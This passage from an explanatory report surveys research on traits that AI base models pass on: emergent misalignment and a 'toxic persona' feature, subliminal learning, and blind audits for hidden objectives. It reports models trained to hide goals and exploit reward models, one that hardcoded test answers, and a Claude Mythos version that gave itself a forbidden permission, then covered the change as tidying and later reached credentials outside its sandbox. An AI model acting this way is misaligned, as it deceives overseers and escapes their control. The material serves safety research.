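In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on one kind of answer.

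They then asked each copy 44 other questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers led to broad misconduct, while training on the correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten ways to get money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This second network breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 whose activity on the 44 questions had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the model with each, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model answered.

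The feature that controlled misconduct most strongly was labeled "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misconduct. The increase in its activity distinguished misaligned copies from aligned ones without error, whatever the subject of the training data. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although those copies scored zero for misconduct.

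Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong car advice makes a bad character more active because that is one way to make such advice more likely, but it makes the character's other habits more likely too. The training answers fit both "give bad car advice" and "be a villain", much as CoinRun's training levels fitted both "get the coin" and "go right". This case is not goal misgeneralization as defined earlier, though, because the training signal rewarded bad answers.

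It also doesn't show that the copies of GPT-4o share a goal. They answered single questions rather than acting over many steps, and their misconduct differed. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety across eight open models and 13 datasets, where models with about the same overall rate of misconduct could behave very differently. The copies of GPT-4o seem to share a disposition but express it differently.

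### Whether the villain was there before fine-tuning

There is good evidence that GPT-4o had a representation of a toxic persona before it was fine-tuned on bad advice. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the activations of the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining text, so the feature reflects something already in that model. Steering with the feature also produced misconduct in a GPT-4o that had not been fine-tuned on the bad advice.

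Reinforcement learning gives more indirect support. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is one number per answer, which carries far less information than thousands of written examples. So little information seems more likely to strengthen an existing character than to build a new one.

The method would miss a feature that fine-tuning created, because an autoencoder trained before fine-tuning can only show existing features becoming more or less active. The GPT-4o that the researchers steered had also been through OpenAI's post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The experiments therefore do not show what the same direction does in the base model.

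In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for models fine-tuned on good advice on the same subjects. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature, linked to "evil" or "uncensored" assistants, raised the rate to 62% without any training on bad advice. Llama's best feature had about as much effect as fine-tuning, and Qwen's had less. Only about a fifth of the features chosen for steering induced misalignment, but features picked at random almost never did.

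*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty direction from Llama 3.3 70B and applied it after fine-tuning on risky financial advice had misaligned the model. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the steering method. The original direction still partly corrected the model, so fine-tuning had apparently not rebuilt its representation of honesty.

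Similar features appear in models from different companies, so they probably come from shared data, like the hospital signatures in pathology models. Vetter and colleagues looked for likely sources by running a million web pages through the models, and the features were most active on pages about villains, domination and coercive control. The companies do not publish their pretraining data, so these pages only indicate the kind of text that may have shaped the features.

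Fine-tuning on the human-written pages did not produce coherent misalignment. GPT-4o mini also turned the same material into questions and answers. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time after fine-tuning on these, compared with 4.0% after fine-tuning on questions and answers based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the phrasing typical of a language model made the difference.

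The strongest alternative explanation gives the fine-tuning itself a larger role. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models learned the narrow task first and became misaligned later, so stopping training early usually avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Finding consistent misalignment only in very large models is hard to reconcile with Vetter and colleagues' results on much smaller ones, but the two studies used different scoring, and Domingues and colleagues warn that measured rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the thresholds.

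Overtraining and a pre-existing character are compatible explanations, because the base model could already contain the character while the length and content of fine-tuning determine whether the assistant adopts it. The change is also easy to undo, at least in GPT-4o. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the model misaligned by insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The base model therefore contributes a representation of bad characters, which it may need to understand fiction, and whether the assistant misbehaves depends on how developers train it afterward.

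### Adding and removing documents about AI

Changing the pretraining data directly tests what pretraining contributes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using language models with 6.9 billion parameters, to find out whether pretraining on a lot of text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model behave like them.

One study compared four base models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents. The first used ordinary data. For the second, a blocklist removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI and hostile references to other non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth used the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the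 other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant an aligned and a misaligned action. One question, for example, asks whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles. The researchers wrote no documents for the questions drawn from textbooks, which therefore test whether the effect generalises. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

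| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. They raised the rate by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other (random guessing would give 50%). The filtered model provides better evidence for the concern, since removing ordinary discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points.

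All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. Post-training narrowed the gap from 36 points to 25, leaving about 70% of it.

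The model given examples of misbehaving AI throughout pretraining had a lower rate after post-training than the model with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But adding the bad examples only towards the end of base training left a lasting increase. An undesirable trait in a base model can therefore persist through post-training or disappear, and its strength beforehand doesn't predict which.

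All four models received the same post-training, so it cannot have created the differences between the finished models. This makes the study unusually good evidence that a trait can originate in pretraining and survive post-training, although pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat runs with other random seeds. The trait may have survived because little in the post-training data bore on it, just as the yellow square never appeared in the downstream pictures. The safety examples in that data mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power.

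The inherited trait is again a disposition. The questions test which action a model picks for an AI assistant in a short scenario, and these models are too weak for researchers to test whether they would carry it out. The most serious alternative explanation is that the synthetic documents taught the model which answer is typical of an AI in such stories, with little effect on how it would behave elsewhere. The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data.

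### Frankness and kindness after preference training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tested whether preference training makes models with different starting points alike. They used a psychological model of polite speech, in which a speaker chooses a remark $u$ about, say, a friend's cake. The cake deserves $s$ stars, and the remark's overall value is

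$$U = \omega_{inf}\,U_{inf}(u;s) + \omega_{soc}\,U_{soc}(u) + \omega_{pre}\,U_{pre}(u;\phi)$$

The first term rewards telling the truth, the second rewards making the listener feel good, and the third rewards appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. That balance is $\phi$, where 1 means wholly informative and 0 means wholly kind. For a one-star cake, "terrible" scores highest on the first term and "amazing" on the second, while "not amazing" is a compromise. One can estimate how a language model weights the three terms from the remarks it picks across many such stories.

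Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained one version of each model with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs, and another with PPO, which learns from a reward model's scores. This gave four systems from each starting model.

The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. One dataset pushed both models towards informing and the other towards kindness, but Qwen still gave more weight to informing than Llama did, and less to how it came across. Only $\phi$ clearly converged, and only under PPO, where it reached about 0.7 for all four combinations of model and dataset. Under DPO, it moved close to 1 for Qwen but stayed more balanced for Llama.

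This design meets the fourth condition better than most of the others, because several systems from one starting model kept a common leaning that systems from the other did not, even though all were trained on the same new data. The leaning, toward frankness or tact, is a disposition because neither is the correct way to answer a question about a cake. But it may come from the instruction tuning that both companies had already given their starting models, rather than from pretraining. Each method also made only one pass through the data, and longer training might have made the systems more alike.

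### A love of wolves in lists of numbers

Models with a common base can also pass traits to one another. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "student" model sometimes picks up a trait from a "teacher" model when trained on data the teacher generated, even if the data seems unrelated to the trait. This effect is called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a particular animal, and the teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune the student on the numbers without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's more often than it did before fine-tuning.

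The transfer occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model has three weights, $a$, $u$ and $v$. Its tendency to write a certain number (its number output) is $u \times a$, and its preference for wolves is $v \times a$, so both depend on $a$. The teacher's weights all start at 1. Training it to prefer wolves raises $a$ and $v$ to 1.1, which also raises its number output to 1.1. One student starts from the teacher's original weights, and another starts from different weights that give the same initial number output. Each student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's new number output.

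| Model | $a$ | $u$ | $v$ | Number output | Fondness for wolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Student with the same start | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Other student, before | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Other student, after | −1.05 | −1.05 | 1 | 1.10 | −1.05 |

Both students learn the numbers equally well. The preference for wolves grows stronger in the first student and weaker in the second, because in the second student's network the number and the preference depend on $a$ in opposite ways.

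The general argument also concerns a single small step. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each weight at the common starting point. The teacher's outputs on the unrelated data then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

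$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

Multiplying by the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

Whatever the data are about, the student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever the data reflect any of that change. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also tends to lower that loss. The argument requires both models to have the same Jacobian $J$, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) notes is guaranteed by a common starting point. A student that starts elsewhere has a different Jacobian, so the product can be negative.

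### From one step to a whole training run

Real training takes thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first, and that later steps may go in a different direction once the models have moved away from their starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the process over a whole training run, using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher was trained to classify digits. The student started from the same weights and was trained only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

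The student classified 55% of real digits correctly, when guessing would give about 10%. Its steps pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit classification. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction), but the overlap was positive on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The weak but persistent overlap therefore caused the transfer in this network.

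The evidence from language models is more fragile. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when the matrices added by low-rank adaptation (LoRA) were of intermediate size, and that it disappeared with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that full fine-tuning did not pass on the trait in three open models. The effect also depends on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without one.

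These results suggest that subliminal learning does not reliably pass dispositions between language models, at least open ones. The effect is not purely an artefact of LoRA, since it also appeared in the digit network, where all the weights were trained. Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. The amount of data needed is another practical limit. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that published demonstrations typically need tens of thousands of examples.

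The trait in the wolf experiment is a disposition that came from the teacher's system prompt. The base model contributed only the way its weights tie unrelated outputs together. This is closer to the shared susceptibility of robot policies than to an inherited proxy. It also complicates the search for faults in a base model, because two systems could share a trait due to their common base even though the base never had it.

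## Auditing a model's internals: what blind tests have found

Researchers had planted or already suspected most of the proxies described so far, such as the yellow square on the dog pictures and the robots' camera angles. A representation-level audit examines a model's internal features, rather than its outputs, to find faults that nobody has thought of, preferably before anyone builds on the model. The best evidence on whether this works comes from blind tests, in which one group hides a fault in a model and another group tries to find it.

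### One examination for many systems

The main reason to audit a base model is that it avoids duplicated work. If a hundred developers build on CLIP, one group of auditors could discover that it relies on printed text and tell them all, so that each developer doesn't have to discover it separately. Auditors might also catch problems that a developer would miss, since a good overall score can hide false alarms, as it did with the COVID-19 classifier. BiLRP traced the similarity of two X-rays to the text printed on both, and Kauffmann and colleagues stress that it needed no record of where an image came from and no particular downstream task.

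Developers could share a repair in the same way, such as removing CLIP's text features. But sharing saves less work when adaptation creates the fault, as it did with the robots' camera angles. Auditors of π0's backbone could at most have warned that the backbone made such shortcuts likely.

A more basic objection is that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, since printed text may be a spurious cue on an X-ray but is useful on a road sign. Kauffmann and colleagues concede that even the encoders that responded to people in pictures of fish had learned something that may be useful for many downstream tasks. The problem, they write, is that these encoders suppress the features of the fish. Auditors who don't know the task can't tell which features are faults, and if they delete everything suspicious, they will make the model worse for some users.

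One reply is that auditors can report which features a model over-uses and let each developer decide whether they matter, much as a food label lists nuts without calling them harmful. A hospital would treat over-reliance on printed text as a warning, but a mapping company might see it as a reason to use the model.

This is a good reply, but it needs a definition of "over-uses" that does not depend on a task. One candidate is the share of a similarity that comes from a given feature. In the invented X-ray example, matching tags supplied 6 of the 10 points. However, the share depends on which pictures the auditors compare, and a developer's own pictures may be quite different, like the guitar pictures that revealed bias in a CLIP model that had seemed fair. A useful report would therefore have to cover many kinds of picture, which reduces the work saved.

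The objection is weaker for some features of language models. Few developers want an assistant that deceives its users, whatever the task. But deleting a deception feature could still do harm, because a novelist might want a model that can write a convincing liar.

### Four things an audit has to do

An audit has to find features that nobody suspected. If the auditors already know the proxy, they can usually run a crossed test on the model's behaviour and have little need to examine its internals.

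An audit has to separate the features a model uses from those it only encodes. Robot policies stopped following the camera angle after task scrubbing, but Gerigk and colleagues could still read the task from the policies' visual tokens. To show that a model uses a feature, auditors have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

The third requirement, which applies only to base models, is that an audit must predict behaviour after adaptation. This looks difficult. In the yellow-square experiments, the base model's sensitivity to the square poorly predicted the adapted models' sensitivity, and action margin works only on robot policies that are already fine-tuned.

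Finally, the auditors have to keep false alarms manageable. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, of which 10 are harmful, and an audit detects 80% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It produces 8 true flags and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so only one flag in seven is worth acting on. With the same detection rate, the result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms:

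| Harmless features wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 1% | 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 1 | 89% |

A second check can remove most of the false flags. If the auditors put all 58 flagged features through another test with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, about six true flags and two or three false ones remain. However, the two tests together miss almost four of the ten harmful features. Two methods that read the same activations are also likely to share some mistakes, which would make the second check less useful than in this example.

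Real models have far more than 1,000 features. With the 2.1 million in Wang and colleagues' autoencoder for GPT-4o, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce more than 100,000 false flags. Wang and colleagues could narrow the list by looking at what had changed in the misaligned copies, but someone auditing a base model that hasn't been adapted yet has no such copies.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

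Most of the blind tests on language models have included a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that revealed the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Researchers use it because individual neurons are hard to interpret, as each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. In its basic form, an autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

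$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do so.

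In an invented example, an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, "printed text" with the direction (1, 0), "face" with (0, 1) and "road sign" with (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 units of text plus 4 of face, for a total strength of 7, or as 5 units of road sign, for a total of 5. The penalty favours the second description because its total is lower. That description is correct if the picture was a road sign, but if it was a face beside some text, the autoencoder has described something that isn't there, and the loss would not reveal the mistake.

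Tools of this kind already exist for some base models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of autoencoders for every layer of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and selected layers of a third. They trained most of the autoencoders on the pretrained models, and some on one instruction-tuned model for comparison. They note that the cost of training a full suite had kept much of this research inside companies.

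### Searching for a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues reported the best-known blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models by writing what it had learned they overrate, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then examined the model for worrying behaviour without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. Three teams could inspect the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

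The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The game shows that people can find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. It doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, since the fourth team had no access to either the model's internals or the training data. Four teams are also too few to rule out differences in skill.

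People can play a blind auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed it many times. In one run, an interpretability tool led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. A single agent found the model's hidden objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

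Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning the auditing game, which supports the view that the internals mattered, at least to agents. But the researchers developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the success rates may be too high. Outsiders auditing a base model also often cannot search its training data, because many companies do not publish it.

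### Internal tools compared with output-only tools

We can't tell which auditing tools are worth using by testing them on only one planted objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or making up citations about AI safety.

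Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into some models using 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and into others using 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour. The milder method taught a model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. They report that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the stronger method.

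The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in each test it had at most one additional tool. After its investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The main overall results were:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
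|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

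The best tools used only the model's outputs. Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text, which may weaken the habits it learned as an assistant. The tool was useful only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for it. On its own, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

The five internal tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering scored 11 points below the agent with no additional tool, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. But text completion with the helper reached 86.6% on the same models. For models that had learned from conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference, and with the stronger training against confession they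 lowered success by 3 to 4 points on average.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model, although they helped in individual cases. One model, for example, was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in only one of 16 runs by chatting, and in eight of 16 with an autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance and criticism of governments. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led the agent to it in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the output-only tools did so in 15.

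Good evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. On a model that cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent missed this clue and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering caused the opposite problem. Steered models often admitted to misconduct they had never learned, and the agent wasted effort following these false leads.

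Another failure is directly relevant to base models. None of the internal tools helped to find that one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Three of the five tools, including the autoencoder, used activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which presumably contained nothing to trigger the behaviour. An auditor examining internals can see only the features that the chosen inputs activate. For example, BiLRP could reveal PubMedCLIP's reliance on text because the X-rays had text on them.

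These results may understate the value of internal tools for two reasons. First, Haiku 4.5 was a weak investigator by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding around a tool may matter less as agents improve. Second, output-only tools have an advantage on chat models, which can be led to talk about themselves, whereas an image encoder such as CLIP returns only a vector. An auditor could still compare CLIP's vectors for pictures with and without text, but would first have to suspect that text might be a problem.

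The test may also be too easy because the researchers planted every behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small part of a model's representations and may leave clearer traces than a fault that developed gradually. *AuditBench* offers some evidence of how much the planting method matters, with average success across all tools ranging from 51.3% for the easiest kind of model to 22.2% for the hardest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar method to judge explanations of models' behaviour, says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

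The benchmark also tests something different from a base-model audit, because all 56 models have the same base and the faults were planted during fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that they did not remove Llama's existing quirks, and that an agent might find one of those instead. Under their scoring, finding a real inherited fault would count as a wrong guess.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

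In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a more practical task and concluded that the field had invested too much in them. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by tricks absent from the detector's training data. They compared two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. One used the full activations, and the other used only a few features from an autoencoder.

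They had expected the autoencoder's probe to generalise better. With only a few meaningful features to work with, it should have been less able to pick up accidental cues in the training data. The results went the other way:

- The probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on new kinds of disguise.
- A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data.
- A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the new ones.
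- A probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations was also significantly worse on new prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

Part of the problem was that Google had trained the original autoencoders on pretraining text, so they did not fully match the chat model. Training them further on chat data closed about half the gap. This matters for the third requirement of a base-model audit, because a list of features made before adaptation may describe the adapted model less well.

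The same project had a small success closer to the purpose of an audit. From the autoencoder's features, Smith and colleagues found that the harmful and harmless prompts, which came from different collections, differed in formatting, for instance in whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A detector could have learned to spot brackets instead of harm. They removed these differences before the comparison. They note that this was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, since the other probe might otherwise have learned the differences. This was a Clever Hans feature that nobody had planted, although it was in the data and not in a base model.

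*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results on sparse autoencoders concern the wrong kind of task. In detecting harmful requests, for example, the researcher already knows the concept and only needs to locate it, which a probe trained on labelled examples does well. An autoencoder needs no labels, so the paper recommends using it to suggest concepts the researcher had not considered, including spurious correlations in existing models.

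The distinction is sound, and it favours autoencoders for the first requirement of an audit, but the evidence is less favourable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that autoencoders looked promising for identifying spurious correlations and poor data, but they got similar results with simpler methods. Autoencoders added little in *AuditBench*, which appeared after the position paper and also tests discovery, because the agent doesn't know the behaviour in advance.

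An autoencoder's list of features may also be incomplete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. But if it held for the model with 10 harmful features, the list would include fewer than one of them on average, and an auditor who found nothing would have learned very little.

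For now, autoencoders seem best suited to suggesting hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. Smith and colleagues roughly agree. They wrote that they were keeping autoencoders as one tool among others and were particularly hopeful about using them to explore mysterious failures, as in the game that Marks and colleagues ran.

### What laboratories examine before release

Anthropic has made the examination of internals part of its testing of new models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic says that it experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating behaviour. (Attribution graphs map how features influence one another and the output.)

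Tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from the same year, better show what such tools contribute. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version that added code to a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had. It then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying, which someone reading only the model's comment might have believed. While the model did this, features that researchers had labelled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active. A tool that translates activations into ordinary language rendered the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

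In this case the researchers had already caught the behaviour, and examining the model's internals helped to explain it. Feature labels also need to be interpreted with care. In another test, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model emptied some files that it lacked the tool to delete. The model carried on, so the feature's activity did not by itself predict what the model would do. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features had affected the output, which partly separates features the model used from those it only encoded. Anthropic was fairly confident that the behaviour came from attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means rather than from a hidden goal.

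Behavioural tests have become harder to trust, which strengthens the case for examining a model's internals. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials outside its test environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would pass a crossed test for the wrong reason, much as Hans did. Anthropic therefore weighs behaviour alongside interpretability research, monitoring during training and external testing.

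*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) adds that models increasingly reason without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of understanding models completely. Its researchers now spend more time monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of past incidents.

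Anthropic has also tested its own audits, and published one result in early 2026 as *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. An overt saboteur is comparatively easy to catch because its outputs reveal the sabotage to anyone who sets up the right situation. A subtle fault inherited from pretraining would be harder to catch.

These audits examined models that were close to release. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the autoencoder for Mythos Preview came from a snapshot of the model in post-training, not from the base model. None of these accounts describes auditing a base model, recording the audit's predictions, and then checking them against the systems built from that model. The closest to a shared audit is the testing of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which have the same underlying model. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested that model in one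 round before release. But the two products differ in their safeguards, not in further training, so the testing could not show what survives adaptation.

The nearest research example is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-4o, since their autoencoder came from the base model. But they started with misconduct they had already seen and looked for the feature behind it, whereas a base-model audit has to identify features before the misconduct appears. Auditors could try this with the public autoencoders for Gemma 2. They would publish a list of features likely to cause trouble, and a second group would then adapt Gemma and a different base model on the same data. If the flagged features predicted the faults of the Gemma systems better than randomly chosen features did, the audit would meet the third requirement.

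### What European law requires providers to disclose

An audit helps other developers only if they hear about the results. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well. A known tendency to rely on printed text seems to be a limitation in the ordinary sense.

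The Act is less specific about faults of this kind than that wording suggests. Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Known spurious features are not on the list. Annex XI, which covers the technical documentation that providers keep for the authorities, includes methods for detecting bias in the data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate and adversarially test them, but the Act doesn't say they must examine a model's internals. A provider that never looks for a Clever Hans feature therefore has nothing to disclose about it.

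Many of the base models in the earlier cases may not have to follow these documentation rules. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also reserve the term "general-purpose" mainly for large models that can generate language, images or video. An encoder such as CLIP, which only turns pictures and text into vectors, would probably not qualify, even though developers can build many systems on one.
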